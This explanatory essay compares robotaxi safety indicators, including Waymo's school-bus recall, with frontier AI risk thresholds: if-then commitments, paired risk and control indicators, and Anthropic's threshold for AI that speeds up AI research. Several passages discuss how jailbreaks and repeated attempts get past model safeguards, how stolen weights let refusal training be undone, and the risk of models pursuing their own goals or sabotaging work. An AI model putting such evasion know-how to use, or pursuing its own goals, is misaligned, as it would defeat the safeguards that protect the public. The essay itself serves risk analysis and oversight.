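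The intervals don't cover errors in the benchmark. Police never hear about many human crashes, and Waymo raises the injury benchmark to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the other rows, which probably makes its advantage there look smaller than it is. On the other hand, it leaves a crash out of the serious-injury count until it has the police report. Adding three crashes to that count would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%.

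Researchers at Waymo have published two comparisons of this kind in a peer-reviewed journal. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes and a 55% lower rate of police-reported crashes, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo reports that it found 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections. The latest figures are little changed, at 93% and 96%, though the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

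Insurance claims support the same conclusion. A study with the insurer Swiss Re covered 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only people driving recent car models. Waymo took part in the study, but insurance claims are a separate source of data from police records.

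The record for the whole fleet is now long enough to judge injuries, airbag deployments and serious injuries, but not deaths. Results for a single city, crash type or road type are harder to judge. Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same distance, but a fleet no safer than those drivers would still have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo has had nine head-on crashes that set off an airbag, against an expected 13, and that difference isn't statistically significant. It has driven too little on freeways to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers.

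### Do frequent crashes predict rare ones?

Waymo's crash record allows a rough test of whether minor crashes predict severe ones. Deaths are too rare to use in this test, but engineers can check whether the fleet's injury crashes predict its serious-injury crashes.

In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 involves a serious injury or a death. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but three were. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the benchmark's, the chance of three or fewer would be under 1%. A prediction based on airbag deployments in any vehicle is also too high, at about eleven serious crashes. A prediction based only on deployments in the Waymo car itself is 2.6, very close to the actual three.

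The mix of crashes probably explains much of this. Waymo has nearly eliminated injury crashes at intersections but has only halved front-to-rear ones. Front-to-rear crashes therefore make up 48% of its injury crashes, compared with about 17% in the human benchmark, and they tend to be less severe. A car hit from behind is also less likely to deploy its own airbags, which may be why that measure worked better. Waymo doesn't publish fault, so its summary figures don't show how often its cars were the ones hit.

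An engineer who now adopted airbag deployments in the company's own cars as the leading indicator for serious injuries would be choosing it after seeing the results, based on 13 deployments and three serious crashes. A fair test would fix the predicted ratio now and check whether it holds over the next 270 million miles. The human ratio overestimated the danger here, though it would underestimate the danger from a fleet with few minor crashes but severe failures.

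There have been too few serious crashes for a comparison between Los Angeles and San Francisco to show whether injury crashes are a good guide to serious ones. Los Angeles has had 58 injury crashes, none of them serious, and San Francisco has had 55, two of them serious. Even if the same share of injury crashes were serious everywhere, Los Angeles would have had a 39% chance of having no serious ones.

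Near misses and hard braking need the same kind of test. Engineers could check whether districts or software releases with more hard braking per mile also had more injury crashes. Waymo has enough data to try this, with 183 injury crashes. Outsiders can't run the test because Waymo's downloadable files cover miles, crashes and the human benchmark, but not braking or near misses.

Hard braking may also mean something different in a robotaxi. People often brake hard because they noticed something late, but a computer may do so as a precaution. If so, a software release that makes robotaxis brake hard more often could lead to fewer crashes with pedestrians and more crashes in which another car hits the robotaxi from behind, and a single crash total would not show either change.

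Simulation is another source of early evidence. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because replacing a speeding or drunk driver with a law-abiding one removes the cause of the crash. The method also replays only crashes that people had, so it can't reveal mistakes that only the software makes, such as one that Waymo's cars began making in the autumn of 2025.

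### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until it has finished. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up public buses and school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, adds that the feature for making way predated the release but caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions.

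Waymo rolled out the release widely in mid-September. Its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to five miles per hour for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers investigated a rise in how often cars passed school buses and found the fault. A safety committee decided on October 30 to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and every car had it by November 17. On December 2, after comparing the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses, the company's safety board decided on a recall. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the correction. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

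None of this appeared in the crash record. In the nine weeks between the wide release and the end of the update, the fleet drove perhaps 18 million miles, enough for about 12 injury crashes at its usual rate. If a car had also hit a child, the count might have been 13, which is within ordinary variation. The count of school bus passings rose at once because it measured the behaviour directly. In UL 4600's terms, the claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus was false, and a measure tied directly to that claim showed this before anyone was hurt.

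People outside the company also found the problem. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025) after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around the front of a school bus while students were getting off. NHTSA had one incident, but it knew the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judged there had probably been others. The recall report gives only the month of Waymo's own analysis, October, so it doesn't establish whether Waymo's engineers started before NHTSA did.

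The Atlanta case prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review video from its bus cameras. Its drivers had not reported any problem, but the video showed Waymo cars passing buses illegally about 20 times since August, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* reports. Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault, and the difference may have been an early sign that the fault was not the only cause of the illegal passes.

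Waymo cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the update. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, reports that five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software acted correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer, so correcting the earlier fault could not have prevented this. One of the meta-SPIs that Ratiu and colleagues proposed is meant to catch this situation by counting violations that return after a repair.

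In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents took place after Waymo had said the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many stopped school buses the cars encountered.

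### What to divide the violations by

The same missing number makes it hard to compare Waymo with human drivers. The Austin district had mailed more than 6,700 school-bus citations since August 2025, against 19 recorded Waymo violations, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. These totals favor Waymo because few of Austin's cars are robotaxis. An opinion piece in School Transportation News compared rates per vehicle instead. It reported that one in 263 ordinary vehicles had passed a bus illegally, compared with one in four Waymos, a rate 65 times as high. But this comparison favors human drivers, because a robotaxi may be on the road all day while a private car sits parked.

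School bus violations are best measured per encounter with a stopped school bus. Nineteen violations in 1,000 encounters would be alarming, while 19 in 100,000 might be better than the rate for local drivers. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle, along with the values of the measures Waymo used to assess safety. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but the public can't check this claim without the number of encounters.

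Even with the right denominator, 19 violations by one fleet differ from 19 by separate drivers. A district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that people who get a ticket tend not to reoffend, whereas "The Waymos were not learning". Every car runs the same software, so a ticket has no effect until engineers change the program, and that change can reach the whole fleet within days. The kerb example's assumption that incidents are independent fails here. A bad release can raise the violation rate in every car at once, so engineers need to compare releases as well as yearly totals.

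### Is a good average enough?

Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that a favourable average crash rate doesn't make a vehicle safe. In his December 2025 post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman describes problems that a net failure rate can hide. A fleet could reduce total harm while shifting some of it onto a group that was safer before. It could also drive negligently in particular situations, or behave in ways that destroy public trust. He also warns about convenient baselines, such as counting only paid insurance claims or comparing easy driving conditions with an average that includes difficult ones.

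Waymo's data partly address these objections. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and uses a local benchmark. Injury crashes have fallen by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists, so the data show no sign that the cars have shifted danger onto people outside them. But children crossing in front of a school bus are a tiny part of the pedestrian total, and the average would look almost the same even if the danger to them had risen sharply. The objection about negligence also remains, because a person who drives past a school bus while a child is crossing has broken the law and can't use years of careful driving as a defence.

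Those who rely on crash rates reply that the alternative to a robotaxi is usually a human driver. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing a slightly safer system early prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. Crash rates also include rare mistakes once they injure people, while a list of violations leaves out the benefit of a fleet that has prevented an estimated 841 injury crashes. This is a strong argument for letting the service operate but a much weaker one for tolerating a known fault, since a company can restrict the cars where the fault matters and keep most of the benefit. Waymo itself says its crash comparisons don't establish whether the system is safe enough, and it relies on its safety case for that judgement.

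The disagreement affected a real decision in November 2025, when the Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company would comply. Waymo declined the district's request. A pause would have protected children with little downside if Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers around school buses, but it could have made the roads slightly more dangerous if they were better, because some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Knowing how many school buses the cars had encountered would have helped greatly in determining which was true.

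The following year, after problems around freeway construction zones, Waymo instead restricted freeway driving until it had found the causes. It began to resume on June 25, 2026, nine days after it started updating the software, according to NHTSA (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November the company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles twice on the same day, because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo's published crash comparison covers only surface streets, so it could not have provided early warning of the freeway faults.

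## If-then commitments and paired indicators for frontier AI

Waymo can check its leading indicators against 183 injury crashes. Frontier AI developers have no such record for catastrophic harm, so they have to decide beforehand which test results should make them act and what they will do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop this approach in 2023, explained it in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have specific safeguards in place if a model has a specific capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are missing.

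### A tripwire and what follows it

Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers action a tripwire. His main example is a model that can advise a novice on making a chemical or biological weapon as well as a human expert could. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant experience. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Very few people today have both the expertise and the wish to do this, and a model that could replace the expert would remove the need for expertise.

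The commitment then requires the developer to reliably prevent even determined users from getting such advice from the model, and to make it very unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Someone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't provide both safeguards should not release the model or even store it.

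The ideal test would give novices a laboratory and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare their results with those of a control group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky describes more practical substitutes. Novices could attempt equally difficult laboratory work with a harmless pathogen. They could also work with a human expert over chat, which would show where they need help. The cheapest tests are sets of questions about biology and chemistry, which were the most common kind when he wrote. Answering them is much easier than guiding someone through the whole process, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, as long as the testers drew out its full abilities.

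Easy tests stop being reassuring once models pass them. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. In one, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous capability, but no practical test could show this, so the developer should act as if the model had it.

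Strong safeguards can take years to build, so the tests have to give a warning before a model reaches the tripwire. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when tests show that the capability is near. If the safeguards aren't ready by then, the developer would probably have to pause development, because the commitment rules out even storing an unprotected model.

This arrangement can appeal to people who disagree about AI. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon would get safeguards soon, while those who never expect them would see little more than testing. Karnofsky reserves tripwires for threats with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion, and for safeguards that need long preparation. His other five tripwires concern state weapons programmes, persuasion, two kinds of cyber capability, and the automation of AI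 research, for which Anthropic also has a threshold.

He acknowledges that the list is rough. He and his collaborators chose the tripwires after talking with experts and informally estimating damage, and none of the underlying threat analysis had yet appeared in an in-depth public report. He also discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.

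He accepts two limits that set if-then commitments apart from the driving method. First, they suit a small number of sudden catastrophes and work poorly for harm that builds up over many small incidents, the kind on which driving engineers have their best data. Second, an escape clause lets a developer drop its commitment if a less careful competitor is about to overtake it. That may be a realistic concession to competition, but it has no bearing on whether the model is safe, just as a carmaker could not defend a failed claim about its brakes by showing that a rival's were worse.

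### Deriving the safeguard from a risk tolerance

Karnofsky's commitment requires that users "reliably fail" to get dangerous help, but it doesn't specify how reliably. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, offer a way to work this out in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). They object that companies' policies don't define a maximum level of risk, or risk tolerance. Without one, risk can keep rising as models improve, even if the company follows its own policy.

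The tolerance should ideally combine probability, severity and time, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to quantify, a developer can describe the harm in words and limit its probability. Campos and colleagues give the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should set the tolerance, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft by limiting catastrophic failures to one per billion flight hours. Until regulators do so for AI, developers should set and publish their own.

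The developer then translates the tolerance into two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for the size of a risk, such as a model's score on a dangerous task. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests it blocks. Each KRI threshold is paired with a KCI threshold. Once a model reaches the KRI threshold, its safeguards have to reach the KCI threshold.

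Any two of the risk tolerance, the KRI threshold and the KCI threshold determine the third. A tolerance and a KRI threshold together determine the minimum safeguards needed. A developer that can't improve its safeguards can instead find the most capable model it can run within the tolerance. Campos and colleagues think this second use is more realistic because few safeguards exist against the worst risks. If the developer can't reach the required KCI threshold, it must pause development.

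KCIs cover three types of protection. Containment KCIs concern theft of the model, and outside auditors should check them. Deployment KCIs concern misuse, and could include the number of conversations per month in which users get round the safeguards (jailbreaking). The third type would measure positive evidence that a dangerously capable model won't cause harm by itself, such as how much researchers can explain of its internal workings. Campos and colleagues acknowledged that no method yet gave strong assurance of this kind.

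*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* gives a hypothetical example of paired indicators based on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. If a model scores 60%, the developer must protect it to a stated security level to keep the annual chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%. Leading models scored about 20% when the paper appeared in February 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached roughly 60% later that year, and by July 2026 the top score was about 93%. A developer that had adopted this threshold would have had months to prepare, but would soon have needed a harder test to tell its newer models apart.

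Companies have been slow to adopt numerical pairs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one company's policy at zero for numerical deployment KCIs, because it contains none, and at 25% for showing that its paired thresholds keep risk within a tolerance. The company considers whether the remaining risk is low enough, but it has not shown in advance that its safeguards would suffice.

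### An example with 20 attempts a year

As an invented example, suppose that 20 groups a year try to use a model to carry out a serious attack, and that each would have a 1% chance of success with the model's full help. Without safeguards, there would be 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If the tolerance is 0.01 a year, or one a century, the safeguards can let through at most 0.01/0.2 = 5% of attempts, so they must stop at least 95%.

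In general, if N is the number of attempts per year, p is the chance of success with the model's help, T is the tolerance and c is the share of attempts that the safeguards stop, the developer needs

N × p × (1 − c) ≤ T, so c ≥ 1 − T/(N × p)

The table keeps the 20 attempts and the tolerance of 0.01 and varies only the chance of success.

| Chance of success with the model's help | Successes per year without safeguards | Share of attempts the safeguards must stop |
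|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.01 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.2 | 95% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 97.5% |
| 10% | 2 | 99.5% |

At a 0.05% chance of success, the model uses up the whole tolerance without safeguards, so the KRI threshold belongs there. Above that threshold, doubling either the chance of success or the number of attempts halves the share of attempts that can be allowed through. The example assumes that a group does no harm once the safeguards stop it, but it might turn to another model or succeed by itself.

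Developers can measure only some of these inputs, such as a model's score on a test and how often safeguards stop people paid to attack them. Experts have to judge what a test score implies about the chance that a real attack would succeed. Estimates of the number of attempts also rely largely on judgement, though records of past crimes help more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons. The tolerance can't be measured by experiment because it is a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

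A developer can also easily measure the wrong percentage. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of individual requests, and one successful request gives a group all the help it needs. A group that tries ten times, with independent results, has about a 40% chance of getting through (1 − 0.95^10). To stop 95% of such groups, the filter would have to block about 99.5% of requests. A developer that reported the share of requests blocked as the share of groups stopped would greatly overstate its protection.

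Testing the KCI takes far less data than testing a death rate. If safeguards stopped exactly 95% of attempts, the chance that they would stop 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. Stopping all of 59 independent test attempts therefore supports the 95% figure by the same standard that required 275 million miles of driving without a death. For 97.5%, testers would need 119 attempts. The numbers are small because testers can stage attacks on a safeguard at will. However, the result applies only to real attackers who are no more skilled or persistent than the testers.

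Nobody could verify the tolerance itself this way. In the example, if the safeguards failed completely, there would be 0.2 successful attacks a year on average, 20 times the tolerance, but still an 82% chance of a year without one.

### How these thresholds compare with an SPI

Before a model reaches a capability threshold, its developer can argue that it is safe because it is unable to do serious harm. The threshold works like a safety performance indicator (SPI) because crossing it shows that this claim is false. But an SPI violation reveals a mistake in an argument that engineers expected to remain true, whereas AI developers expect their models to cross the threshold eventually and must then make a different argument for safety.

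That new argument depends on safeguards, and the KCI measures whether they work as claimed, which makes it the closer counterpart to an SPI. If the safety case claims that safeguards stop at least 95% of attempts, and tests show that they stop 80%, a claim the developer relied on is false. The model may already be in use, so the developer has to restrict it, find the cause and fix both the safeguards and the argument, much as a robotaxi company would.

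| | Capability threshold | KCI threshold | SPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a claim | The model can't guide a novice to a weapon | The safeguards stop at least 95% of attempts | The car detects pedestrians well enough |
| Source of data | Tests of the model | Staged attacks and monitoring of use | Tests and records from the fleet |
| Does the developer expect a breach? | Yes, as models improve | No | No |
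| Response to a breach | Rely on safeguards instead of inability | Restrict the model and repair the safeguards | Restrict the fleet and find the false assumption |
| Later check on the threshold | No record of catastrophes | No record of catastrophes | Crash records |

Another difference is that an SPI is most informative when it is breached, whereas an early-warning test such as an easy biology quiz is most informative when the score is low, because a model that can't answer the questions probably can't guide a novice either. A high score doesn't settle whether the model can, since answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. A developer that treats a high score as a breach is being cautious, and may later find with a harder test that the model was still below the real threshold.

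A KCI threshold also changes with the model. In the example, safeguards that stop 96% of attempts are good enough for a model that gives attackers a 1% chance of success, but not for a successor that gives them a 2% chance. Developers therefore have to recalculate the KCI threshold for each new model, just as UL 4600 requires carmakers to consider whether a software update changes their SPIs.

Unlike a car's pedestrian detection, AI safeguards face opponents who look for weaknesses. A blocking rate can fall overnight if someone publishes a new jailbreak, and a monthly count of jailbroken conversations includes only those the developer notices. A car's records similarly omit pedestrians it fails to detect, although collisions eventually reveal some of them.

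### What experts and developers think of thresholds

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and its partners, reports the views of 166 experts. The team had invited 379 people, mostly from a network that advises the OECD. In September and October 2024, participants rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The questions covered what thresholds should measure, who should set and verify them, and what companies should do after a breach.

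The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average score of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). The idea that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43, and the idea that governments alone should set them scored −0.42. The experts preferred panels that include companies, governments, researchers and the people affected.

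Respondents wanted both capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm (1.07). They agreed almost equally that weak model evaluations make capability thresholds difficult (1.21) and that unreliable risk estimates make risk thresholds difficult (1.23). They thought risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model (1.22), but were neutral on a strict ban whenever a model exceeds one (0.00). They supported a pause when a model crosses a capability threshold and adequate safeguards aren't available (0.83), though they also agreed that it is unclear which safeguards would be adequate (1.13).

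Experts in private companies were neutral on whether capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other experts tended to agree (0.70). Company experts were also less keen on telling an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold. The survey collected opinions in late 2024, and only 116 people finished it. Schuett and colleagues point out that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea at all, so the survey may have made thresholds seem more desirable than participants thought. Their definition of a capability threshold also included adequate safeguards, which blurs the distinction between a KRI and a KCI.

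The companies give their reasons through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares three types of threshold. Limits on the computing power used in training are easy to check but predict danger poorly, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing power. Risk thresholds are the most closely tied to harm, but there is little historical data for estimating risk. The Forum regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise, but accepts that they can fail to account for how people will use a model after release.

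The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two steps that most members follow. The first is to determine whether a model has a capability that could enable extreme harm. If it does, the second is to determine whether the developer can safely release it or train it further once safeguards are in place. This is close to the pairing of KRIs and KCIs, except that the second step usually relies on an overall judgement instead of a calculated minimum.

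Developers also have to choose what to compare the risk with. Some use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023. Others count only the risk their model adds to what is already available, including competitors' models. The Forum warns that the second approach allows "risk creep", in which many small additions become a large one. Tolerances can add up in the same way. If ten developers each allowed 0.01 successful attacks a year, the total would be 0.1 a year, or one a decade instead of one a century. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total that society will accept, so someone would have to divide it among the developers.

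### Turning benchmark scores into risk estimates

Researchers have begun to estimate the inputs that the invented example assumed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the general procedure. Researchers first estimate yearly losses without AI from the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage per success. Experts then judge how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task. A computer combines thousands of random draws from these estimates into a range of yearly losses.

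Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert had to supply about 50 estimates for just one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about probabilities, and their disagreement about those quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked that baseline. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

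To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were close to the human experts', but the human experts sometimes predicted an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model's. The simulated experts estimated that the AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. Losses appeared to fall in the other two, partly because the simulated experts' ranges were narrower than the baseline's. These decreases look more like a fault in the method than a finding about crime. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions but hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree.

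Their models also assume that attackers can use everything the AI can do, so they estimate the danger without safeguards, which is only half of the KRI and KCI calculation. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) attempt the other half for cyberattacks in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, subtract the harm that would happen without AI, and ask how far a developer would have to restrict access to keep the remainder below a limit.

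Under the researchers' central assumptions, unrestricted public access to the model would add about $67 billion of harm a year. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with public access, which is a KCI of 98.5%. The result depends heavily on the estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The permitted access would be about 7.5% at the low end of that range and about 0.75% at the high end. Most of the other inputs are the researchers' own assumptions. The $1 billion limit comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, whereas the estimate adds up a whole year of attacks.

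Anterola and colleagues base their proposed capability threshold on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, not on these figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the attack without help. No model had done so before 2026, but two models released in April 2026 have. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten runs, and Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. The test must use a fixed amount of computing, because models get further with more.

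To guard against a lucky result, they would act only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate is above zero. But with the standard method they name, a single success puts that lower end above zero, so the condition adds no protection. The test can just as easily miss a capable model, since one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs.

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose any number for biological weapons. This is a serious gap because biological attacks are among the main catastrophes that if-then commitments are meant to prevent.

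### The choice between capability thresholds and risk thresholds

The main argument for capability thresholds is that a developer can test for them now, and a clear pass is harder to dispute than a risk estimate. A risk estimate multiplies several uncertain quantities, so a tenfold disagreement about any of them changes the result tenfold. In the example with 20 attempts a year, suppose one expert puts the chance of success at 0.3% and another at 3%. The first estimate would require safeguards that stop 83% of attempts, and the second 98%. A company that wants to release its model has a reason to prefer the lower estimate. Participants in the Oxford survey shared this worry, giving a score of 1.44 to the statement that companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold.

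One argument for risk thresholds is that capability is only one cause of harm. The same model is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if only a few approved customers can use it, and its danger also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well potential victims defend themselves. Murray and colleagues object that if-then commitments don't measure risk, so developers can't know how much their safeguards reduce it or whether the reduction is enough. A common unit of harm would also make policies easier to compare. OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to additional expected harm, so a model could cross one company's threshold without crossing the other's.

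Every capability threshold also implies a judgement about acceptable risk. A developer that requires safeguards at one level of ability but not at a lower one has decided that the risk below that level is tolerable, even if it hasn't written down a number. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between using risk thresholds to make decisions directly and using them indirectly, where a developer sets its capability thresholds using risk estimates and then acts on test results. The indirect approach seems better while the estimates are so uncertain, because the developer has to settle the disputed assumptions before it has a finished model that it wants to sell.

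A developer using the indirect approach still needs to report the uncertainty honestly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against settling too early on simplified risk scores when one danger may involve many interacting scenarios. In the example, a developer could publish both experts' figures and adopt the 98% requirement until better evidence justified a lower one. It would then compensate for its uncertainty with stronger safeguards, and would have a reason to fund research that might reduce that uncertainty.

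## Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research several times as its models got closer to meeting it. Anthropic added the threshold in October 2024 to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it first published in September 2023 and which many other developers used as a template. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that the threshold had been met, and later that month it delayed training its next model.

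### Two levels in 2025

In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels, which also appear in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for Anthropic. For a model at this level, the company had to protect the weights against most thieves, but not against states that specifically targeted it. It also had to identify in writing the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels.

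The upper level, AI R&D-5, was the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". It required, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Anthropic quantified this level in effective compute, which counts better methods as extra computing power. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computing power behind leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 2.8 a year and improvements made after the main training run by another 3. Together, these come to about 35-fold a year. The threshold was two years of such progress in one year, or 35 × 35, which the company rounded to 1,000-fold.

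Doubling the rate of progress therefore means squaring the yearly factor, which is much harder than doubling what researchers get done. Suppose AI made the research-driven improvements, which now give an 8.4-fold gain a year (2.8 × 3), arrive twice as fast, while computing power still grew 4.2-fold a year. The total yearly gain would be 4.2 × 8.4², or about 300-fold, which is less than a third of the threshold. To double the overall rate, those improvements would have to arrive about 2.7 times as fast.

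Anthropic promised to use equally strong interim measures if the safeguards for a model weren't ready. If it couldn't, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and would not train another model at least as capable until the security was in place. The policy specified these steps only for the lower of the two security standards. A footnote also allowed the company to lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

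### Why the lower level became hard to rule out

The 2025 policy offered a quick way to show that a model was below both levels. If a model could not handle a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, it could not automate AI research either. Once a model can do such tasks, someone has to judge whether it could also do a junior researcher's whole job. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross AI R&D-4, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

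Tests had stopped being useful because the models were passing them. The models had nearly saturated Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills, and outside testers had the same problem. Understanding AI, a technology newsletter, reported that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's tasks are also well defined and easy to check, unlike much of a researcher's work.

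Anthropic also surveyed its staff, and heavy users of its models estimated that AI had made them about twice as productive at the median and more than three times on average. People often overestimate how much AI helps them, so these figures are weak evidence. A controlled trial would be better, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how METR's trials had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the trials probably understated the effect. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken. Since the surveys probably overstated the effect, its true size could lie anywhere in a wide range between the trial results and the survey estimates.

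The 2025 policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic, as a safety case does. If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. As the evidence weakened, Anthropic therefore came closer to having to treat the threshold as crossed, whether or not its models could replace a junior researcher. It responded sensibly at first. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of its statement.

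### What version 3.0 removed and added

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with one, which a model would cross if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This was close to the old upper level. Dropping the lower level also removed the duty to write a case about misaligned models. Anthropic now recommended such a case, along with security against states, to the whole industry, but said it could not commit to following these recommendations on its own.

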